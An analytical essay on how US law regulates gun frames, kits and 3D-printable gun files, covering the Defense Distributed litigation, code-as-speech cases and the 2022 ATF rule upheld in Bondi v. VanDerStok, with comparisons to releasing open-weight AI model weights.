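# Printable gun files, the regulation of gun parts, and what they suggest for open-weight AI models

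## What US law controls in a gun, and why design files and model weights are harder to control

Since 2013 people have been able to download plans for a gun and make some or nearly all of it on a 3D printer. That year Defense Distributed, an American group led by Cody Wilson, posted the files for a single-shot plastic pistol, and no government has since managed to take such files out of circulation. US regulation instead focuses on a physical object, the part of a gun called the frame or receiver, and on the kits that supply it in unfinished form. Some AI companies now publish their models for anyone to download, and people who worry about misuse of those models face a similar question about whether controlling a physical input can limit misuse if nobody can withdraw the information.

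A material control is a rule on a physical input or a machine, unlike a ban on sharing a file, which is a rule on information. Material controls are most effective at a chokepoint, a step that most routes to a harm must pass through and that few suppliers control. Since 1968, American gun law has relied on something like a chokepoint by regulating one part of the gun and leaving nearly all the others alone. Both the law's reach and its gaps follow from that choice.

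### The part that counts as a gun

Before federal law singled out one part of a gun, the Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered a weapon and "any part or parts" of it. Senator Dodd told colleagues in 1965 that treating every small part as a weapon had proved impractical. Congress agreed, and the Gun Control Act of 1968 replaced the older phrase with "frame or receiver." *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2021), a proposed regulation from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the agency that enforces federal gun law, recounts this history.

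Because of that substitution, American shops can sell most gun parts much as they sell other hardware. A barrel, slide or stock is not legally a firearm, so the buyer needs no background check and the seller keeps no firearms record. Silencers, and devices that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun, are exceptions and have their own strict controls.

The frame (on a handgun) or receiver (on a rifle or shotgun) is the main structural component, to which the firing parts attach. Cohen and Long (2025) explain in *Firearms*, a guide for members of Congress, that every firearm has one and that it legally counts as a firearm by itself. Anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in frames needs a federal licence. The maker or importer must engrave or cast a serial number on each one and keep permanent records of where it went, and the dealer who sells it to the public must check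 the buyer.

It can be hard to decide which part of a gun is the frame or receiver. The definition that regulators wrote around 1970 described a housing for the hammer, the bolt or breechblock, and the firing mechanism. A revolver holds all of these in one piece, but an AR-15 rifle divides them between an upper and a lower half, and many modern pistols have no hammer. For decades ATF used its judgement and treated the lower half of the AR-15 as the receiver. Then several courts read the definition literally and found that the lower half did not qualify. ATF warned that if other courts did the same, as many as 90 percent of the guns in the United States might have no regulated part. The chokepoint is therefore partly a legal convention. Officials have to pick a component and update the definition as designs change, and for some years the definition was well out of date.

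### What the serial number makes possible

Two safeguards depend on the frame, one before the sale and one after a crime.

Under the Brady Act of 1993, licensed dealers must run a background check through a national system operated by the FBI before they hand over a gun. The buyer fills in a form, and staff compare the details with records of people whom the law bars from owning firearms, including fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and people under certain domestic-violence orders. Staff then answer "proceed", "denied" or "delayed". If a delayed check has no final answer after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale unless state law forbids it. *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by the gun-control group Everytown, says the system has stopped more than 5 million sales. Federal law does not require a check when the seller is a private person who is not in the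 gun business, so even fully marked guns can change hands outside the system.

Tracing is the safeguard after a crime. Police who recover a gun send its markings to ATF's National Tracing Center, which identifies the manufacturer or importer and follows the gun through wholesaler and retailer to the last known retail buyer, as ATF's *Fact Sheet* describes. The centre handled nearly 655,000 requests in fiscal year 2025. It has no national register of gun owners to search. Dealers hold their own records until they close, and ATF notes that in 2012 Congress permanently barred it from spending money to centralise them. A trace therefore works only if each business in the chain recorded the gun's serial number.

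A gunman who killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022 left his weapon behind. Police had not yet identified him when a trace produced his name as the gun's original buyer, and they arrested him within hours. ATF (2026) describes the case in a leaflet defending its tracing centre, and says that roughly 75 percent of traces yield a lead that investigators can use. That figure is the agency's estimate of its own service, and a lead may not solve the crime, since the last recorded buyer may have sold the gun years earlier or lost it to a thief. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that some critics think the value of serial numbers is overstated. Even if they are right, a gun with no serial number and no sales record gives the tracing centre almost nothing to start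 from.

### Guns that never meet a dealer

Federal law requires licensed businesses to put serial numbers on guns, but it doesn't require this of a person who makes a gun for personal use. A gun without a maker's serial number is called a ghost gun. Most ghost guns are privately made, and the preferred term in official documents is "privately made firearm".

Kits made such guns much easier to produce. A kit is a set of parts, including an unfinished frame or receiver, that a company sells for the buyer to complete at home. ATF had long considered many unfinished frames not yet frames, so companies could sell them without a serial number or background check. The 2022 rule brought many kits within the legal definition of a firearm. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that a Texas judge has since held the rule unconstitutional and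 blocked its enforcement for one manufacturer and one gun-rights group's members on some products.

Printing is another way to get a gun without going through a dealer. A 3D printer makes an object from a design file, which is a digital model of that object. Everytown sorts printed guns into three classes, and the important difference for regulators is how much each class still depends on commercially sold gun parts.

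In the most common American class of printed gun, the maker prints the frame or receiver and buys everything else. Congress stopped regulating the bought parts in 1968 but kept regulating the frame or receiver. No licensed dealer needs to be involved. A country that also controls barrels and slides can make this route much harder. Hybrid guns avoid those controls because they are mostly printed, and the rest is general hardware that was not made for guns and that no jurisdiction regulates as a gun part. Almost fully printed guns need only trivial items that are not printed. The 2013 pistol was one of these, and it could fire only a few shots before it broke.

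### Why nobody can recall a file or a set of weights

A physical recall works because the maker produced a limited number of objects and each is in one place. A file can be copied without limit and kept in many places at once. Everytown cites a 2023 study by the forensic researcher Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues, who found more than 1,000 distinct gun design files at some 2,100 places online, including ordinary services such as Google Drive. One popular site claims more than 15,000 downloads for a single pistol design. If a company deletes its copy, the other hosts still have theirs, and anyone who saved the file can post it again.

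AI models now circulate in a similar way. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. (People often call such models "open source", though most developers do not release the training data and code.) *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls these releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw weights it has already released. The framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open models itself, so this description does not come from opponents of openness.

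Like gun files, model weights can keep spreading after a hosting site takes them down, because people who already have them can pass them on by other means. NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, makes this point in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released one of its models over the file-sharing system BitTorrent. BitTorrent users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy for a court to order offline.

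An AI company gives up more control by publishing a model than a gun designer does by publishing a file, because the designer never had any power over the people who used the file. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. Some safeguards address serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several developers added protections to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Users of an open-weight model can remove such protections and share the altered version.

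The open models in circulation are also not far behind the best closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate that the most capable open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. In biology, OpenAI's own tests in August 2025 put its open model gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses this result to argue that decisions made before release now matter most. That was one test and the models are now old, but it suggests that the gap can be very small in the areas where people worry most.

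*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to model weights, on its own, pushes the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. This is called displacement, when wrongdoers move from a controlled source to an uncontrolled one. The argument is strongest for weights that are already public and weaker for unreleased models, whose developers still have all the powers they would give up by publishing.

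Weights are easier to control than gun files in one respect. Even after release, the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, whereas a gun file needs only a cheap desktop printer. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. NTIA notes that takedown requests are more likely to work against large, heavily used models, because those tend to run in commercial data centres. Neither constraint applies to smaller models.

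### Four tests for a chokepoint

Whether control of such an input can make up for lost control of the information depends on four questions:

1. Is the input necessary to the harm?
2. Is its supply concentrated?
3. Can suppliers tell dangerous orders from innocent ones?
4. How easily can users substitute something else?

They apply as much to computer chips and synthetic DNA as to guns. Sellers of synthetic DNA may check orders and customers before supplying it, which is called synthesis screening. The frame or receiver is a good test case for them because the results are so mixed.

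A printed gun needs a frame just as a factory gun does, so the frame at first seems to do very well on necessity. ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2022), the final rule, describes it as a component necessary for the weapon to function. But the frame does not have to come from a licensed manufacturer, and the law's safeguards attach only to the commercial supply.

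Gun supply is spread across many licence holders. Cohen and Long count 132,383 active federal firearms licences in fiscal year 2023, including those of manufacturers, importers, dealers and some collectors. ATF carried out 8,689 compliance inspections that year, about one for every fifteen licences, and revoked 170 licences. The licensing system imposes a common set of duties on a very large number of sellers, who risk losing their business if they break the rules. This may be enough to regulate commerce, but it doesn't constrain a person with a printer who sells nothing.

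Sellers and regulators can distinguish dangerous orders from innocent ones by checking the goods or the customer. The law regulates finished guns by screening customers, because a sport shooter and a murderer may buy the same pistol. Earlier in the supply chain, it is harder to tell whether the goods are gun parts at all. ATF's 2022 rule excludes unformed blocks of metal, liquid polymers and other raw materials because nobody can identify them as parts of a gun. Printer plastic seems to belong in the same group. Companies that sold kits dealt in half-made objects, which fall between the raw block and the finished frame.

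The frame's biggest weakness as a point of control seems to be that people can find substitutes for it. Depending on the class of printed gun, a maker can replace the controlled part alone, every part that any country controls, or nearly the whole weapon. Each step has made the gun less reliable or harder to make, though Everytown reports that newer designs are more durable and easier to assemble. An imperfect control can still reduce harm if enough would-be offenders are impatient, unskilled or unwilling to trust a homemade gun. The ease of substitution can also change after a control takes effect. While kits were cheap and legal, few people had much reason to improve the alternatives, so a regulator who measured substitution then would probably have underestimated it.

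## 2013–2024: the attempt to stop the files, and whether code is speech

Before American regulators turned to kits, the federal government tried to control the design files. In the main federal cases, no court held that the Constitution, including its protection of free speech, barred the government from restricting gun files, and some restriction applied for most of the period. The policy failed because the files kept circulating. A government that wanted to restrict AI model weights would need to know whether it faced a legal obstacle or the practical one of stopping circulation, and the legal question is still unsettled.

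### The 2013 takedown

Defense Distributed began posting gun-related files free online in 2012, and in 2013 it added its single-shot pistol, the Liberator. On 8 May 2013 the State Department wrote to ask the group to take the files down. Judge Davis (2016) sets out the department's reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*. US law lets the president control exports of weapons, and of technical data about them, through a catalogue called the Munitions List, which then included ordinary firearms. Officials thought the files were probably technical data about listed weapons. Because foreigners could download them, officials treated posting them as exporting, which requires prior permission.

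Judge Jones pointed out in her dissent that in nearly forty years of munitions controls the department had never before tried to enforce them against someone for posting files on the internet. But the penalties ran to more than a million dollars and twenty years in prison, so the group complied and applied for rulings on whether its files needed a licence. The department took nearly two years to answer. It decided that six of the original files fell under the export rules, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

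The answer came far too late for the original files. Jones quotes a figure of hundreds of thousands of downloads before the takedown, and copies were on The Pirate Bay and other sites outside the group's control.

Defense Distributed also sold the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine that could finish a metal rifle receiver largely automatically. Davis notes that the State Department restricted exports of the files that ran on the machine, but not of the machine itself or its manual. A material control would have done the reverse, restricting the equipment and not the information.

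### Why the group lost in 2016

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued. They argued mainly that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that bars speech until an official approves it. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would suspend the requirement during the case. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

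A party that wants such an order must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable injury, that this injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the order would not damage the public interest. Davis decided the case on the balance of harms and the public interest, without asking who would probably win. He reasoned that the group would lose its rights only for a while if the court wrongly refused the order, but if the court wrongly granted it, every file posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever" and a later ruling for the government would be worthless.

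The group had used the same permanence to argue that the restriction was pointless, since the Liberator files were already everywhere. Davis replied that the order would also let the group release files it had not yet published. His reply seems right, and it applies equally to unreleased AI models.

Jones objected that her colleagues had skipped arguably the most important condition, the likelihood of success. Nearly anything posted online is hard to recall, so under the majority's reasoning a government with a serious security interest could block almost any digital publication for as long as a lawsuit lasts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar argument in *Are 3D-Printed Guns a Threat to National Security?*, which describes its brief asking the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. The full Fifth Circuit had already declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme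 Court did not take it.

### How the files moved to the Commerce Department

The government then gave up the position it had successfully defended. Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019) reports that in April 2018 the State Department was still telling the trial court that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security. Later that month it settled, agreeing to alter the Munitions List temporarily so that the files could go online and to give Defense Distributed a letter authorising publication.

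Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop this. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the change at the end of July 2018 and set it aside on administrative-law grounds in November 2019. Defense Distributed had its files back online only briefly.

In January 2020 the federal government tried again, this time with full regulations that moved most commercial firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued. The Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published* reports that they argued officials had not properly assessed the effects on world peace and national security, and that the new limits on posting files had loopholes. In March 2020 they won an injunction that kept the files under State Department control. The Ninth Circuit, the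 appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, in an opinion by Judge Nelson (2021). First Amendment Watch explains that the dispute was over whether judges may review a decision to take an item off the Munitions List at all. Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted at the time that the ruling did not rest on the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

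The files therefore passed to the Commerce Department on 26 May 2021. Under the department's notice, the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), a publisher needs a licence to post any file that software can turn, with little or no further work by the user, into machine instructions for a complete gun or a frame or receiver. International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021), a trade lawyers' commentary, adds that the department treats a posting as a release to every country and allows none of the usual exceptions, so openly posting such a file without a licence is an illegal export, whatever its format.

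The states had predicted that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files, a phrase that appears in Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*. That description looks too strong, but the rule's current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, names firearms and frames or receivers and does not mention magazines or barrels. The regulators carried the 1968 definition over from metal parts to files, and most parts of a gun stayed outside it.

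The larger gap is domestic. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) that it does not regulate transfers of firearms software between US persons inside the United States. A company that checks where its customers are can lawfully supply Americans with a file that it may not post openly. Defense Distributed has done this since 2020. It screens visitors to its website, turns away people outside the country and sends files by encrypted transfer. Any customer who passes the screening can repost the file anonymously, which would be illegal but hard to trace.

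### State bans on distributing files

States can regulate distribution within their borders, and New Jersey was the first to act against Defense Distributed. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue the company for creating a public nuisance if it kept publishing printable-gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

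In November 2018 New Jersey's legislature passed a law that covers this route too. It bans unlicensed gun printing and makes it a crime to distribute "by any means" files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, if the recipient is in the state and is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The law also covers receivers, magazines and other components, which makes it broader than the federal rule. Delaware and California have also passed laws against distributing gun files. California is now pursuing several people who live thousands of miles away for hosting them, according to the gun-rights outlet Bearing Arms' *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026). A state can bring such cases against hosts elsewhere in the United States, but they are slow, and the state's chances against an anonymous host abroad are poor.

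### How far suppression failed

Schaufelbühl and colleagues' 2023 count of more than 1,000 designs is the best available measure of how the policy turned out. They also found a surge in 2021 and 2022. The Commerce Department's licence requirement took effect in May 2021, so the supply of designs grew quickly while open posting from the United States required permission. The surge might have been larger without the requirement, but the requirement was too weak to keep the files scarce.

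The law did work on Defense Distributed itself. The company took its files down in 2013 and posted no new ones online between that year's letter and the 2016 ruling. It took its files down again in 2018, and it now excludes unlicensed New Jersey residents because of the state's law. A known American company with a bank account and a lot to lose will usually obey an order, even one it thinks is unconstitutional. But one publisher's compliance achieves little when thousands of other people have copies and can produce their own designs.

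A rule against releasing AI model weights could likewise bind the few companies able to train the largest models, at least in countries that enforced it.

### Where the idea that code is speech comes from

The legal argument for publishing the files rests on an older dispute over encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules restricted the publication of encryption software as either source code or object code. Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write. Other software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

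Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or the academic paper that described it. He sued and won, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressed no view on object code. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a tool for encrypting messages. The court then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never happened, so the most celebrated decision in this line of cases has no legal force.

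In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit took a broader view. A professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code. They said that what the code can do matters only when a court decides whether the government has justified its restriction. For that decision they chose intermediate scrutiny, which a restriction passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and limits speech no more than necessary. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules the professor was challenging passed that test.

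A court can accept that code is speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code passing from one programmer to another is speech, but it upheld the restriction under intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the code made a computer do. New Jersey could defend its own law in much the same way by pointing to what a gun file makes a printer do.

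### The Third Circuit's test

The challenge to New Jersey's law took more than seven years to produce an appeals ruling on free speech, largely because federal courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed about which of them should hear it. Judge Krause (2026) delivered that ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, for a unanimous Third Circuit panel on 12 February 2026. Her approach is less favorable to publishers than the Sixth Circuit's. She considers the code's function when deciding whether the First Amendment applies at all, and she requires the publisher to show that the particular use of the code expresses something. Under her ruling, the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

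Krause rejects the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can have effects that express nothing. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to do it, though nobody thinks this makes the robbery speech. She also notes that if all code counted as protected speech, laws against spreading ransomware would be in doubt.

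Under her test, a court looks at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed's claim failed because its complaint lacked detail. The company did not make clear which of its many files New Jersey's law covered, and the law plainly did not cover some of them, such as text files about federal gun statutes. The company asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value but gave no facts to support this. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add them, and it declined.

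The panel therefore never decided whether a printable gun design is speech. *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from Everytown's legal arm, which filed a brief supporting New Jersey, has a title that goes further than the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) took nearly the opposite view, that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. Both readings have some basis, because Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but declined to presume that it does.

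The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with *Junger*, and reports that a federal judge in Florida adopted the test two weeks later in another case. It also stresses that the files do not run by themselves, and that making anything from them takes further software, equipment, materials and human judgement.

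That argument is stronger when a person must do more work to turn the file into a gun. In *Corley* the judges held that a momentary human action, such as starting a program, does not turn the program's function into speech. A design that an engineer studies and reworks for weeks is more likely to count as speech. The Commerce Department drew a similar line when it required a licence only for files that need little or no further work.

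New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court asked for a response anyway, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the state filed one on 25 November 2026. At the start of December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. The petition's other question is which court should have heard the case in the first place, so the justices could take the case without deciding the question about code.

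### Model weights

In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, led a comment making the same argument about AI to NTIA, which was preparing a report on open weights. Many civil-liberties organisations and academics signed it. The press was reporting at the time that the Commerce Department might restrict exports of some AI systems. The signatories cited the cases that treat source code as speech and warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights implicated the First Amendment and unconstitutionally hindered scientific dialogue.

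The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks those cases point the other way. Courts protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to each other, but hardly anybody uses weights that way. A typical model has billions of weights, and they serve mainly as instructions to a computer. He compares the source code for a toy model, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow, with the model's weights, which even a skilled engineer can't interpret.

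He considers the reply that weights are a kind of scientific data, since they compress the material a model learned from. He answers that people mostly use them to run the model, whatever else they may record. He allows exceptions. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would bring in the First Amendment, though the government could still win under a test like the one in *Corley*. A ban on weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate the rights of players. He thinks this matters less in practice because most people use AI through a company's servers and never need the weights.

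Rozenshtein, who generally favours open models, seems right about the ordinary case of a company publishing weights so that customers can run them. He is less convincing on precedent. He writes that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but on Krause's reading of *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that object code is also protected when one programmer shares it with another. Researchers use software to study weights and find out how a model works. A laboratory that released a model for that purpose would have a stronger claim to protection than his general rule suggests, and it could make that claim in answering the Third Circuit's questions about who is communicating with whom, and why.

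Gun designs look somewhat more like speech than weights do. An engineer who opens a design file can see the shape of a part and discuss or alter it, while someone who opens a file of weights sees only numbers. If courts decide that gun files are too functional to be protected as speech, weights released simply for use would have a hard time winning protection. A ruling in favour of gun files would settle less about weights, because a judge could protect a readable design and still regard weights as machine instructions.

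The breadth of a ban would also matter. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, points out that earlier restrictions on open software covered narrow categories such as strong encryption and DVD-unlocking tools, whereas some AI proposals would in practice have ruled out open release of the most capable models. Its example is a California bill, vetoed in 2024, whose safety duties a developer could not have met once a model's weights were public. If a court found that the First Amendment applied, intermediate scrutiny would require the government to show that it had restricted no more speech than necessary. The government could show this more easily for a rule about models with a demonstrated dangerous ability than for one that covered every large model.

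## 2016–2025: kits, the 2022 rule and the Supreme Court

While the dispute over design files moved through the courts, companies were openly selling kits. Many sellers argued that the unfinished frame in the box was not yet a frame, and that they were therefore not selling a firearm and none of the federal rules on gun sales applied to them.

The gap existed because the Gun Control Act of 1968 regulated the frame or receiver without defining either word or specifying how nearly finished a piece of metal or plastic must be to count as one. ATF decided this product by product, as Justice Clarence Thomas recounts in his dissent in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). A manufacturer could send in a sample, and ATF staff judged how complete it was by comparing it with a finished gun of the same type. They did not consider the templates or tools that came with it. A company that knew roughly where ATF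 drew the line therefore had good reason to sell parts that fell just short of it and to make the buyer's remaining work easy in other ways.

Some kits lacked essential parts and required unusual skill and equipment, while others contained every component of a complete pistol. They appealed to both hobbyists and criminals. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the Supreme Court's majority opinion, attributed their appeal to criminals largely to the way companies sold them. Police forces sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government told the Court that its efforts to trace them had been "almost entirely futile."

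President Biden told the Justice Department to write a rule on ghost guns in April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privately Made and Unmarked Firearms* (2022). ATF published a proposal the next month, received 290,031 comments, and issued the final version in April 2022. It took effect on 24 August that year.

### What the 2022 rule counts as a firearm

Part of the rule replaces the outdated definition of a finished frame or receiver with one based on a single component for each type of gun. On a handgun, the frame is the part that houses the sear, a catch that holds back the hammer or striker until the gun fires. On a rifle or shotgun, the receiver is the part that houses the bolt, or whatever else closes the breech.

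This definition would have made the upper half of the AR-15 the receiver, because it holds the bolt, but manufacturers were already putting their serial numbers on the lower half. ATF therefore kept its existing classifications for complete guns, so the lower half is still the regulated part.

Unfinished parts and kits got no such protection. If ATF had earlier decided that a company's unfinished part was not a firearm, that decision was no longer valid, and the company had to work out whether the part counted as one under a new test.

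Under the new test, an unfinished part counts as a frame or receiver once it is clearly recognisable as a gun part, provided that it is designed to be completed or that someone could "readily" complete it. A kit counts as a firearm if it is designed to become a working gun or if someone could readily turn it into one. Much depends on "readily", which ATF defines as fairly or reasonably efficient, quick and easy, though not necessarily the quickest or easiest way possible. The definition lists eight factors:

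- how long the work takes
- how difficult it is
- what knowledge it requires
- what equipment it requires
- whether further parts are needed, and how easy they are to get
- how much it costs
- how much of the object has to change
- whether the work would ruin the object

There is no maximum number of minutes or dollars, and no formula for combining the factors.

When ATF classifies an unfinished part, it may now also consider any templates, tools, instructions or marketing materials that the seller supplies with the part or has "otherwise made available" to the buyer. The quoted phrase seems aimed at companies that would ship these items in a separate box. The same piece of metal can therefore be a firearm when sold with aids for finishing it and unregulated when sold alone. This was probably the most important change for the kit trade, since it removed much of the benefit of leaving a part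 just short of the point where ATF would count it as a firearm. A seller who is unsure can ask ATF for a decision, but must send in the aids and marketing materials along with the sample.

### What sellers must do, and what the rule leaves alone

Under the rule, a licensed company can still sell a kit that counts as a firearm if it puts a serial number on the frame and keeps records, and if the buyer passes a background check. ATF estimated that the whole rule would cost $14.3 million a year. It expected 116 of the country's 60,790 licensed dealers and pawnbrokers to have kits, and it expected one additional licence application. The small number of dealers with kits fits a trade that had mostly grown up outside licensed shops, and the single application suggests that ATF did not expect many unlicensed kit sellers to get licences.

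A licensed dealer who takes an unmarked, privately made gun into stock must put a serial number on it within seven days, or before it leaves the shop if that is sooner. Dealers who already had such guns when the rule took effect got up to 60 days. The number starts with digits from the dealer's licence, so a trace leads back to that dealer. A dealer who repairs an unmarked gun and returns it to its owner the same day does not have to mark it. The rule also requires dealers to keep their sales records for as long as they stay in business. Previously, they could destroy them after 20 years.

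People who make guns for their own use still don't have to mark them. Neither do people who occasionally sell a homemade gun from a personal collection to another resident of the same state, if the sale is otherwise legal. According to ATF (2022), the rule is meant to help trace guns that licensed businesses make, import, buy or sell. A homemade gun that never passes through such a business stays unmarked.

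The rule regulates people who sell objects, not design files, and a person who prints a frame at home from a downloaded file has not bought a frame. The printed frame is still legally a firearm, so a person with a serious criminal conviction would commit a crime by possessing it. Instructions matter under the rule only as evidence of how easily a buyer could finish the part supplied with them. A company that distributes files but sells no parts has no duties under the rule, although the export rules and some state laws may still apply.

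### The road to the Supreme Court

Starting in August 2022, several gun owners, companies and gun-rights groups challenged the rule in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *VanDerStok v. Garland*. Defense Distributed and Polymer80, a leading maker of kits, joined the case. The challengers argued that the Gun Control Act gave ATF no power over kits or unfinished frames. Judge Reed O'Connor agreed in June 2023 and struck down the whole rule. That August, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep the rule in force during the appeals.

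The Fifth Circuit then largely upheld O'Connor's decision. It held that no kit could count as a firearm, however complete, and that no unfinished frame could count as a frame. Because both holdings were absolute, a single convincing counterexample would defeat either one.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 26 March 2025 by seven votes to two. Gorsuch treated the case as a facial challenge, meaning a challenge to the whole rule rather than to its application to a particular product. The government had argued that facial challengers cannot win just by showing that a rule goes too far in some instances, and the challengers had not disputed this in their briefs. The government could therefore win if the Act covered at least some kits and some unfinished frames.

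### Why the majority upheld the rule

Gorsuch's main example was a Polymer80 kit called "Buy Build Shoot". It contained all the components of a semi-automatic pistol, and in an ATF test a person who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes. The Act covers "any weapon" that can fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The Court first had to decide whether a kit of parts is a weapon.

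Gorsuch thought that the kit could be a weapon. Words for manufactured things, which linguists call artifact nouns, often apply to unfinished objects whose purpose is obvious. An author may ask a friend's opinion of her new novel when the manuscript is incomplete, and people say they bought a table at IKEA when they carried home a flat box. The Act also lists the starter gun, which fires blanks at sporting events, as a weapon, although it can't fire a bullet until someone converts it. Since turning the Polymer80 kit into a working gun took no more time or skill than converting a starter gun, Gorsuch concluded that the kit met the test for ready conversion too.

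Gorsuch thought the challengers' best argument was that Congress knew how to regulate collections of parts when it wanted to. It had done so in the 1938 Act, and current law covers combinations of parts for silencers and destructive devices, but the clause on ordinary weapons has no such wording. Gorsuch accepted that this clause is narrower, but it can still cover a kit that contains all the parts.

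The argument about frames was harder for the government because the relevant clause covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon" and does not mention ready conversion. Gorsuch again relied on ordinary usage, and on a nearby provision that requires a serial number on the frame or receiver of every firearm, including some unfinished ones and some, such as silencers, that have no conventional frame. He added that ATF had regulated some unfinished frames for decades. The challengers' lawyer had said at the hearing that they did not object to that older practice, which in Gorsuch's view almost conceded the case.

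He set limits to his reasoning. Just as a heap of sand stops being a heap once enough grains are removed, a kit may be so incomplete that nobody would call it a weapon. The Court left that boundary for later cases. Howe also noted on the day of the ruling, in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”*, that the rule might not apply in challenges over particular products.

### What the dissenters said

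Thomas would have struck down the provisions on both kits and unfinished frames. His argument is most persuasive on frames. Congress wrote "readily be converted" into the clause on weapons and used similarly broad wording for silencers and destructive devices, but not for frames, and judges normally assume that Congress leaves words out on purpose. ATF read the Act the same way as recently as January 2021, when it told a federal court in New York that an unfinished frame is not a firearm merely because someone can readily convert it into one. Gorsuch replied that "any such weapon" refers back to a category that already includes unfinished weapons. But a weapon can be unfinished when its frame is complete, and Thomas points out that this is usually true of starter guns and disassembled rifles.

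Thomas also objected to the way ATF considers the seller's aids. He reproduced two ATF photographs of unfinished receivers and argued that they differed only in the equipment lying beside one of them, which was enough for ATF to classify that one as a firearm. He argued that a template cannot change what a piece of metal is. This is a reasonable objection to how the rule reads the word "receiver", but the rule would be much easier to avoid if ATF could look only at the metal. The majority did not decide how much weight ATF may give to such aids.

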